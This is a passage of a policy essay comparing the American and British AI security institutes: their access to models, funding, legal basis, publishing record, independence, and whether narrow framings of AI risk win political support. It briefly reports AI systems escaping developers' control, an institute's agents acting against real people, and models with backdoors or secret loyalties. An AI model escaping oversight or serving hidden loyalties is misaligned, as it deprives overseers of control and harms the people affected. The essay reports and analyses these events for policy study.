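The American institute did fairly well on access. US AISI signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The xAI agreement is the most surprising, since Elon Musk's company had not joined those that signed up to help the institute under Biden. In July Reuters described testing the leading developers' unreleased models as one of CAISI's main responsibilities.

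The agreements are voluntary, and the White House did not always turn to the institute when it needed technical help. In 2026 it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing weaknesses in software, and did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it. The omission was odd because cybersecurity was the first danger on Lutnick's list for the institute. In September, after AI systems had escaped their developers' control, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. CAISI would be an obvious choice to check whether they comply, but the administration has not said who will do so, according to ABC News.

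UK AISI has had promises of priority access since 2023 and later signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. Ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute's staff were testing the latest generation of models in October 2026, after work with developers and the American government.

Access can also mean being able to test a model without its usual safeguards. This is useful because testers learn little about whether a model can attack a network if it refuses to try. Staff had switched off some safety filters for the July hacking tests that led to the institute's own incident. Neither fact shows that the institute sees models early enough to influence their release, which is the access that Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought was under threat.

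Some of UK AISI's most useful work needs no permission from developers, because it tests models that anyone can download. It found that two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In other tests, published in May, the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend, the minister reported in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). If open models stay only a few months behind, denying the institute access to a closed model would delay its warnings but not prevent them, though even a four-month delay could be serious when the length of tasks models can complete doubles every five months.

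### Political support and legal standing

On 25 June 2026, every member of the House science committee who voted, Democrat or Republican, backed the bill to write CAISI into law. This was the strongest sign of support for the American institute since its renaming. A law would make it much harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the institute or change its remit with a press statement, as Lutnick had done a year earlier.

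It is hard to tell how much the narrower remit influenced the vote, because US AISI already had support from both parties. Cantwell and Young had introduced a bipartisan Senate bill to give the institute a legal basis in 2024, when its remit still included individual rights.

Unanimity also depended partly on what reached a vote. A separate bill that day concerned measuring data centres' energy and water use. The Democrat Luz Rivas had planned an amendment on how that use affects nearby communities, but did not offer it. According to Roll Call, she complained that the Republican majority had threatened to pull the bill if she did. Babin replied that he encouraged robust debate but that nobody should assume an amendment would succeed.

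The committee did, however, approve a bill that would direct NIST to support research and standards for tracing the origin of digital content, a subject NIST had removed from its agreement with research partners in 2025. Lawmakers were therefore willing to bring back part of the old work on synthetic content, at least as a job for NIST as a whole.

Both chambers of Congress still had to pass the institute's bill, and Obernolte was looking for the right level of funding before a vote in the full House. He had also withdrawn an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were also drafting a larger AI bill that would give CAISI a legal basis, set rules for frontier models, provide for monitoring of AI's effects on workers, and override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws is far more contentious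 than the institute is. Combining the two could help the institute if its popularity helps the larger bill pass, or delay its legal basis if states and their supporters in Congress resist.

OpenAI had also asked politicians for more money and support for the institute. Companies rarely lobby for a bigger budget for the people who test their products. OpenAI may want better testing, but it may also prefer dealing with a single federal tester that has no power to fine it over dealing with several states that could.

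British ministers have considered stronger legal protection against some of the dangers UK AISI studies, but they have not proposed a law for the institute itself. In October the Cabinet Office said the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. It would also look at how organisations could report near misses. The institute would supply evidence and technical advice. Even with these changes, UK AISI would have no right to see a model, and a minister could still change its remit in another speech.

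The institute has instead relied on support from the top of government. Narayan gained a seat at the cabinet table, which he described as a sign of how seriously the prime minister took AI. In his October speech, he said the institute would play a significant role in work on international technical standards, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". His appeal to companies that could not adequately control a model's risks, "do not release the system", was not an order.

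Events increased the institute's importance further. The Straits Times reported that on 30 November Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had helped somebody attack the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems the week before. It also reported that he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, nevertheless described the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. If Parliament decided to regulate frontier models, UK AISI would have the most relevant expertise, but it might lose the voluntary co-operation its testing depends on if it became the regulator.

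The American institute is closer to having a basis in law, but the British one has the money, the staff and access to the prime minister. A new British government could quickly withdraw most of these, while a law passed by Congress would be harder to undo.

### The renaming to CAISSI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the federal government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October, CAISI had become CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name. The order very probably explains the change, because other agencies made the same substitution. The NSA (2026), for example, now has a Super Intelligence Security Center.

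Trump objected to the word "artificial". "It's not artificial, it's super," he said in early December (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" at the time, despite the order.

The new term is confusing because officials use "SI" for any AI system, while specialists already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Under the specialists' definition, the renaming would have narrowed the institute's remit drastically, since CAISSI would have had to ignore most of the models people use.

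NIST's current mission page confirms this. It lists the same six tasks for the institute, in the same order, as Lutnick's statement of June 2025. Apart from the institute's name and the replacement of "AI" with "SI", the changes are trivial. NIST had not finished making that replacement, since a post on the same page was about "AI agent evaluations".

Congress may change the name again. The House bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That name would bring back the term that Trump told agencies to drop and add "Security", the word Britain chose for its own institute in 2025.

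### What CAISI stopped publishing

On 16 October the American institute, CAISI, issued its guidance on AI agents that break out of their limits, so the Associated Press's November report that the institute had stopped publishing its research is too strong if taken literally. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarises the guidance as ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting such incidents.

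It published more after the article appeared. On 24 November CAISI released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Earlier in 2026, NIST also published papers on the statistics of model testing and on monitoring AI systems after their release, and announced a joint exercise by CAISI and UK AISI.

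CAISI seems to have stopped publishing results for named models. In November, the latest such assessment on NIST's mission page was of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI finished that assessment under its old name. ABC News reports that by August members of Congress were asking why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on particular systems.

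This is a loss, even though guidance continues. The guide to measuring uplift may help a company test whether its model makes it easier to produce a nerve agent, but a buyer, a journalist or a foreign government cannot learn from it whether any particular model does.

Scale AI, a private company, provided one partial substitute. On 28 October it published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the institute under an agreement from February 2025. The government chose the subject, and the questions concern knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale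 has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

DualChem suggests that the institute's research partners can still publish results about model safety. But Scale sells testing services to governments and companies, and a public institute should not have to depend on a contractor to publish its test results.

### Was the White House responsible?

Staff at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

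The evidence for an informal arrangement is thin because it rests on two anonymous former officials, though the White House has not helped its case by staying silent. The arrangement is also hard to blame for the missing assessments, because Congress was asking about them in August and the request to staff was apparently still recent in November. Fall's departure in July fits the dates better. An institute without a full-time director might well delay anything controversial without being told to.

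It is also unclear whether the halt protects American companies. The assessments CAISI published in 2025 and 2026 mainly covered Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and included American models for comparison. Most of the findings suited Lutnick, but the May 2026 finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower cost did not. If the administration wanted only flattering comparisons, it might have found the series less useful after that. This is a guess, though, and the October guidance's blunt warnings about AI agents suggest that staff could still be frank.

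UK AISI has also moved closer to the head of its government. The Cabinet Office issued Narayan's statement on the summer's AI incidents, and the government's website now lists the institute there, although UK AISI's own website still lists it under DSIT. Reporting to the centre of government therefore does not by itself show that an institute has lost its independence. Whether it can still publish findings that its superiors dislike matters more.

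The British record is better on that test. After its own agents acted against real people and organisations in July, UK AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Although it was embarrassing for a minister about to give the institute more money, Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all of that summer's incidents, including the institute's.

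The letter to Burnham is weaker evidence, because an institute does not need much independence to publish a warning that the prime minister finds useful. The institute's directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on its website, and the Prime Minister's Office (2026) published it under the same title on 30 November, a day after its date. Burnham plainly wanted people to read it. He told MPs that the day should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to Byrne's transcript, and the letter gave him a reason to hold one.

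UK AISI's independence may soon face a harder test. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. UK AISI evaluates both companies' models, and the government that funds this work will now also depend on the companies for a major security project. Khlaaf's warning about evaluators and industry partnerships applies even more to this arrangement than to the 2025 agreement with Anthropic, which involved no money.

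### Which benefits came with the narrower remits?

Both institutes clearly did well on only one of the five measures, access. CAISI reached agreements with more developers than US AISI had, and UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models in October 2026. But both already had good access to some companies before 2025, and both still depend on the companies' goodwill.

Britain's institute received more money after its remit narrowed, but the American one did not, and even its supporters in Congress had only discussed an increase. The British increase came 20 months after the renaming and shortly after a summer of alarming incidents. Neither institute gained a legal basis, though the American one may soon have one.

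The two institutes differ most in their independence. UK AISI published its own failure and its test results, while the American institute lost one director over his ties to a company the president disliked and then stopped speaking publicly about particular models. Politics affected the American institute even though its remit was by then the narrower of the two and omitted bias, individual rights and every other subject that Republicans had associated with censorship.

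## Do these episodes show that narrow framings of risk win political support?

These episodes do not by themselves show that narrow framings win political support. In 2025 the British and American governments both cut politically contested subjects from their institutes' remits, which is some evidence that such subjects are easily cut. But only the British institute prospered afterwards, even though the American one had the narrower remit. The episodes are even less informative about power concentration, where AI enables a small group, company or government to gain control that others cannot check, because neither institute's remit had included it before the cuts.

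### Who makes the dilution objection, and who rejects it?

The dilution objection is that adding contested political harms to a list of catastrophic risks reduces its focus and support. People were making this objection well before either institute changed its name. In March 2024, four months after the White House announced US AISI, Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the term was coming to cover everything from human extinction to the diversity of AI-generated pictures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told him that extinction and unfair bank loans were different problems and needed different names. Someone who had attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee that week worried that if content moderation was lumped together with bioweapons, conservatives might treat all AI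 safety as "woke AI".

Albergotti agreed. He asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He thought mixing such tasks exposes them all to "toxic political discourse". This was a good forecast for the United States. He described US AISI's mandate as ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills, and 15 months later Lutnick's list of its tasks omitted privacy and workforce skills.

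Other versions of the objection are advice to campaigners. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* calls work on bias "left-coded" and recommends keeping some distance from it without appearing to oppose it. *AI safety can't afford a second cause* compares safety campaigners to an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit the Earth, then keeps posting about zoning reform, so that people reasonably wonder how worried she is about the asteroid. The essay partly blames climate activists for the polarisation of climate change, because they took up so many other causes that sceptical Republicans suspected that supporting climate action meant supporting the others too.

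But the essay allows more breadth than its title suggests. It tells campaigners to keep quiet about housing, immigration and the Middle East, but not about the unpopular parts of AI policy. It also lists preventing humanity's full disempowerment among the movement's central aims, and that could easily include stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. One commenter went further, arguing that AI would most likely kill everyone by first producing a dictatorship. On that view, preventing the concentration of power is part of preventing extinction rather than a separate cause.

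In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a popular movement for AI safety would have to recruit people who are mainly worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, and that those concerns could then dominate it. He would prefer many small groups, each speaking for one constituency on one issue, such as artists on copyright, and he is happy for the groups to cover many issues between them. His example is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by working on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

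Alondra Nelson, who later moderated the Princeton session with US AISI, told Albergotti that AI safety had always included social harms and that Britain was the country trying to narrow it. She mentioned teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, and said these issues had "some bipartisan support". If she is right, a broad list of risks need not be partisan.

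In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should cover all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including harm from bias and the private concentration of power. In reply to the worry that catastrophic risks would then get less priority, they say those risks would lose only their automatic priority and would still come first if work on them prevented the most harm. They also warn that if "safety" means only future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

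Their reply is a good one for a research funder who can compare projects on their merits. It is less helpful against the dilution objection, because a politician may reject a whole list over one item.

The broad framing has also been criticized from the left. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, written under Biden, accepts that combining social harms and frontier risks as "safe AI" may be "smart politics", but objects that this leads to standards and reporting requirements and neglects surveillance and workers' loss of power. So even a critic of the broad framing thought it might win support at the time. How much a subject reduces political support seems to depend heavily on who is in office.

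### The argument from 2025

People who want to keep power concentration off lists of catastrophic risks can use the two renamings as evidence. Their argument has six steps:

1. Both institutes started with mixed remits, covering severe security dangers and contested social harms.
2. Both governments kept the security part and dropped the contested part.
3. They dropped it because it was contested.
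4. The security part did better as a result.
5. Power concentration resembles the part they dropped.
6. Adding power concentration to a list of catastrophic AI risks would therefore cost the list support.

The remits were mixed, at least on paper. Bias was a small part of the British institute's research and an optional part of the American one's, but the objection is about how a list of topics looks to politicians, and a single word can attract their attention even if nobody is working on the topic.

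The claim that governments kept security and dropped the contested part is roughly true of Britain but less true of the United States, where Lutnick also left out human oversight and autonomous AI. That should worry anyone who favours a narrow list to protect work on loss of control.

Others had wanted a similar omission, so it was not just an accident of drafting. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), published three months before Lutnick's statement, urged Congress to make the US institute permanent and have it concentrate on "specific, realistic risks". It dismissed the fear of out-of-control AI as a distraction and "science fantasy", but counted persuasive disinformation among the real risks, alongside biological weapons and cyber-attacks. A government that followed this advice would have dropped loss of control and kept disinformation, one of the subjects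 Republicans most disliked. A "narrow" remit can therefore cover quite different risks, and researchers can't tell from the word alone whether their subject will be included.

### Did the governments drop bias because it was contested?

Narrow framings of risk probably did win political support in the United States, but largely because Trump's supporters associated work on bias with censorship. A subject without that association might not have been dropped from the remit, even if people disagreed about it.

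Britain's reason for excluding bias is much less clear. If ministers did it partly to please Washington, the British decision was not independent of the American one. If they did it because other bodies were already responsible for bias, as Sunak's government had argued before the Bletchley summit, controversy may have had little to do with it. Either way, it would be rash to infer a general rule about politics from two linked decisions that allied governments made four months apart, especially when Japan and South Korea kept "safety" in their institutes' names.

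### Did the security work do better as a result?

UK AISI did well after 2025, but its American counterpart, CAISI, mostly did not. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI as safe from abolition but "sidelined". CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, although its staff had apparently tested one of them days earlier. A temporary loan raised CAISI's funding to about $15 million for the year, but UK AISI had almost six times as much. Transformer also reports that in June, a month before CAISI's director resigned, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of particular models, so the vacancy cannot have been the original cause of its sidelining.

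If narrowness brought support, the American institute should have done better than the British one. A defender of the argument can reply that the benefit was survival. Trump's officials might have closed a body that still had individual rights in its remit, and the institute would then have lost even its $10 million a year.

The claim that narrower remits protected the institutes is hard to refute, because nobody can observe what would have happened had the remits stayed the same. It is also plausible, since conservative groups were already searching the US institute's records for work on bias. But the timing is some evidence against it, because the technical staff survived the dismissals at NIST three months before Lutnick changed the institute's name and remit.

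The British comparison doesn't establish that a narrow framing won the extra money, because a government frightened by the incidents of summer 2026 might have given it to an AI *Safety* Institute just as readily.

### Is power concentration like bias?

Both subjects raise the question of who gains and loses from AI, and both make powerful companies uncomfortable. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by a careers advice group, ranks power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world but calls it "spicy". It warns that publicity could provoke opposition from people who expect to benefit, or give them the idea of seizing power. If everyone believes that everyone else is trying to seize power, some may try to do so first.

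Yet the problem has several parts that would look very different to a security official. One danger in the profile is a coup carried out with military AI systems, which somebody might have trained to obey a head of state instead of the law. Another is a secret loyalty, where a model appears to behave normally but furthers the interests of whoever tampered with it. Looking for secret loyalties is very similar to looking for backdoors, which Lutnick explicitly asked CAISI to do in foreign systems. 80,000 Hours points out that audits of a model's real objectives would help against both a human plot and an AI system trying to take over by itself.

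The economic part is more like the subjects that governments dropped. If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes and few citizens had work that anybody needed, the government would have less reason to serve its citizens. Preventing this might require redistribution or breaking up companies, and the parties have long disagreed about both. A politician could reasonably see the search for secret loyalties as security work and the economic part as a left-wing programme.

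Public opinion is the best reason to expect warnings about power concentration to win more political support than warnings about bias. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) cites a University of Southern California survey which found that distrust of Big Tech crosses party lines. In 2019, voters were more concerned about big government than about technology companies, by 58% to 35%. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (Fox News) reports a 28-point shift since then, which puts concern about technology companies about five points ahead. CBS News found that large majorities think AI companies promote the technology partly to give themselves more power.

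Seven in ten Americans say Big Tech companies and their chief executives have too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). An association of smaller technology companies commissioned the survey, so the result deserves some caution.

This agreement may not last. In the Fox News poll, Republicans were split over whether companies or government were worse, and very conservative voters said government by 11 points. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026, according to Axios (2026). If Republicans come to see the AI companies as allies, they may take a warning about those companies' power as an attack on their own side.

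Fear of government power is likely to vary even more, since each party worries most when the other is in office. That fear could still help a campaign for permanent limits, because neither party can expect to govern forever. But a measure against one kind of power can increase another. 80,000 Hours notes that closer government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so. Voters who all dislike concentrated power may therefore disagree strongly about how to limit it.

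### Why an omission is weak evidence about importance

Governments seldom ask their own agencies to investigate dangers from government. A minister who writes a remit is unlikely to name ministers as a threat, even if they are one. So if an institute's remit leaves out power concentration, that is only weak evidence that the risk isn't serious.

When ministers leave abuse of power by government out of a remit, that is only weak evidence that the risk is trivial. Suppose, for illustration, that they would leave it out 99% of the time if the risk were trivial and 95% of the time if it were grave. The omission should then reduce the odds that the risk is grave by only about 4%.

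Bodies that examine governments usually answer to someone outside the executive. Britain's National Audit Office reports to Parliament, for example, and the US Government Accountability Office works for Congress. UK AISI answers to ministers and its American counterpart to the president, so neither was ever likely to be given this job.

The omission of corporate power is a little more informative, since governments routinely regulate companies. But the institutes depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models, which gives ministers a practical reason to leave corporate power out of the remits. In both cases, the remits are better evidence of what a government will accept from its own agency than of what is dangerous.

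### What do experiments on framing show?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related worry, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

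The table shows the effect of reading the catastrophic headlines compared with reading nothing. Figures in bold remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | Not measured | **+0.25** |
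| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. The only sizeable drop was in the perceived impact of immediate harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger experiment a few weeks later. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

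*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study as evidence against the common claim that existential risks distract from immediate harms. The results support that point well, but they offer weaker support for the title's claim that one worry usually strengthens another, because the increases in concern about immediate harm mostly disappeared in the last experiment.

The study offers indirect evidence against the dilution objection, which is that mentioning everyday harms weakens the case about catastrophe. It tested the reverse, whether stories about catastrophe reduce concern about everyday harms. Each group also read only one kind of story, so nobody saw a list that mixed the two. And the study measured concern, whereas the objection is about political support.

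Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring support in a later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least persuasive in each set, so people had to compare the messages even if they approved of them all.

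Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly overall. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and were worst or second-worst among most groups.

Two societal harms did better than both of the catastrophic themes, which counts against the idea that a short list of catastrophes is the best way to win over the public. But the results also partly support the dilution objection, because inequality was unpopular and the weapons messages appealed to Republican voters, whose party was in power. A campaigner who needed the administration's approval in 2025 might sensibly have talked about weapons, even though talking about jobs would have persuaded more people.

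The method shows which messages people prefer but not how many people any message would persuade, so the winning message might still have little effect. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test discriminatory bias or power concentration, and they too presented each theme separately. Their focus groups suggested that people who worry about their jobs rarely turn that worry into political action, since many think it is up to them to retrain.

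Neither of these studies directly tested the dilution objection. To do so, researchers would randomly assign people to read one of three lists: catastrophic risks alone, the same risks plus discrimination, or the same risks plus power concentration. They would then ask whether the government should fund an institute to study everything on the list. Ideally, they would repeat the test with legislators' staff, who are harder to recruit but matter more for an institute's budget.

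Public opinion may have had little effect on the institutes' remits in 2025. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press–NORC poll of October 2026 in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control and 64% thought it was developing too fast. Human oversight is one of the subjects Lutnick left out of CAISI's remit. The poll came 16 months later, after several incidents, so opinion may have changed, but it would be surprising if human control of AI had been unpopular in 2025.

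### The amendment that Rivas did not offer

A committee session in June 2026 is a small but more direct example. Luz Rivas, a Democrat, held back her amendment on how data centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said the Republican majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she offered it. According to Roll Call, she was not sure whether the decision came from the chairman, Brian Babin, or from staff. Babin's reply did not address the alleged threat.

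Without the amendment, the bill passed by 34 votes to 1, according to the Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam's *Rep. Subramanyam’s Legislation to Create Data Center Energy Measurement Standards* (2026). If her account is accurate, the episode fits the dilution objection, because a contested addition put the whole bill at risk and leaving it out kept nearly everyone's support.

But the mention of communities does not by itself explain why the addition was contested. The bill's sponsor, Subramanyam, argued that communities could not make fully informed decisions about where to put data centres without standard measurements, and the committee was still willing to pass the bill. The majority apparently did not mind making the bill longer, either. Obernolte's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) contained an extra section that would have the Energy Department review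 research on liquid cooling for data centres. That review would have helped the industry, while a federal study of strained water supplies might have given the industry's opponents evidence.

Voters seemed less divided than the committee. In September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported a poll showing that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year, and that the concern crossed party lines. So a subject that worries both parties' voters can still be unwelcome to the politicians who control a bill. This weakens the optimistic case that warnings about power concentration will win political support, which relies heavily on polls. Such warnings might be popular with the public but not with the few politicians who decide whether a bill gets a vote.

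The session was about data centres, not catastrophic risk, and Rivas's account gives only one side. It suggests that someone trying to pass a technical bill should find out before the vote which additions the majority will refuse, and decide whether they are worth risking the bill.

### An agency's remit and a list of risks

In much of the dispute over dilution, people confuse advice about what a government agency should work on with advice about what researchers should count as a catastrophic risk.

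Advice to an agency about its remit depends on its expertise, budget and independence, and on what other bodies already do. These factors have little to do with how serious a danger is. In 2024 Biden assigned nuclear risks from AI to the Department of Energy rather than US AISI, which did not imply that nuclear weapons were a minor problem. Albergotti's comparison with workplace safety is persuasive as advice about an agency's remit. An inspector of factory machinery should not also have to run retraining courses, although losing a job can do a person great harm.

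A list of catastrophic risks should depend on how likely, damaging and hard to reverse each danger is. A government's dislike of a subject is no reason to think the danger is smaller. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument for judging every harm on its merits applies much better to compiling such a list than to drafting a remit.

A researcher can therefore put power concentration on the list and still advise a minister not to give it to UK AISI. The researcher could consistently add that someone independent of ministers should study it, with technical help from the institute. 80,000 Hours separates the two questions similarly. It ranks the problem near the top but tells most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. It also suggests saying "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", which changes the tone of the warning but not its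 subject.

If researchers shortened their lists of risks to suit whichever government is in power, the lists would be less useful to everyone else. Readers would take a missing risk as an expert judgement that it was not very dangerous. The lists would also go out of date quickly, since Biden's and Trump's officials had such different preferences.

Public appeals fall between these two kinds of document, and they do aim to win support. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company chief executives signed a short statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If its organisers had added a sentence about the danger of AI companies becoming too powerful, some of the chief executives might well have refused to sign. The broader statement would then have lost support because it asked executives to describe their own companies as a danger, which has little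 to do with the quarrel over "woke AI".
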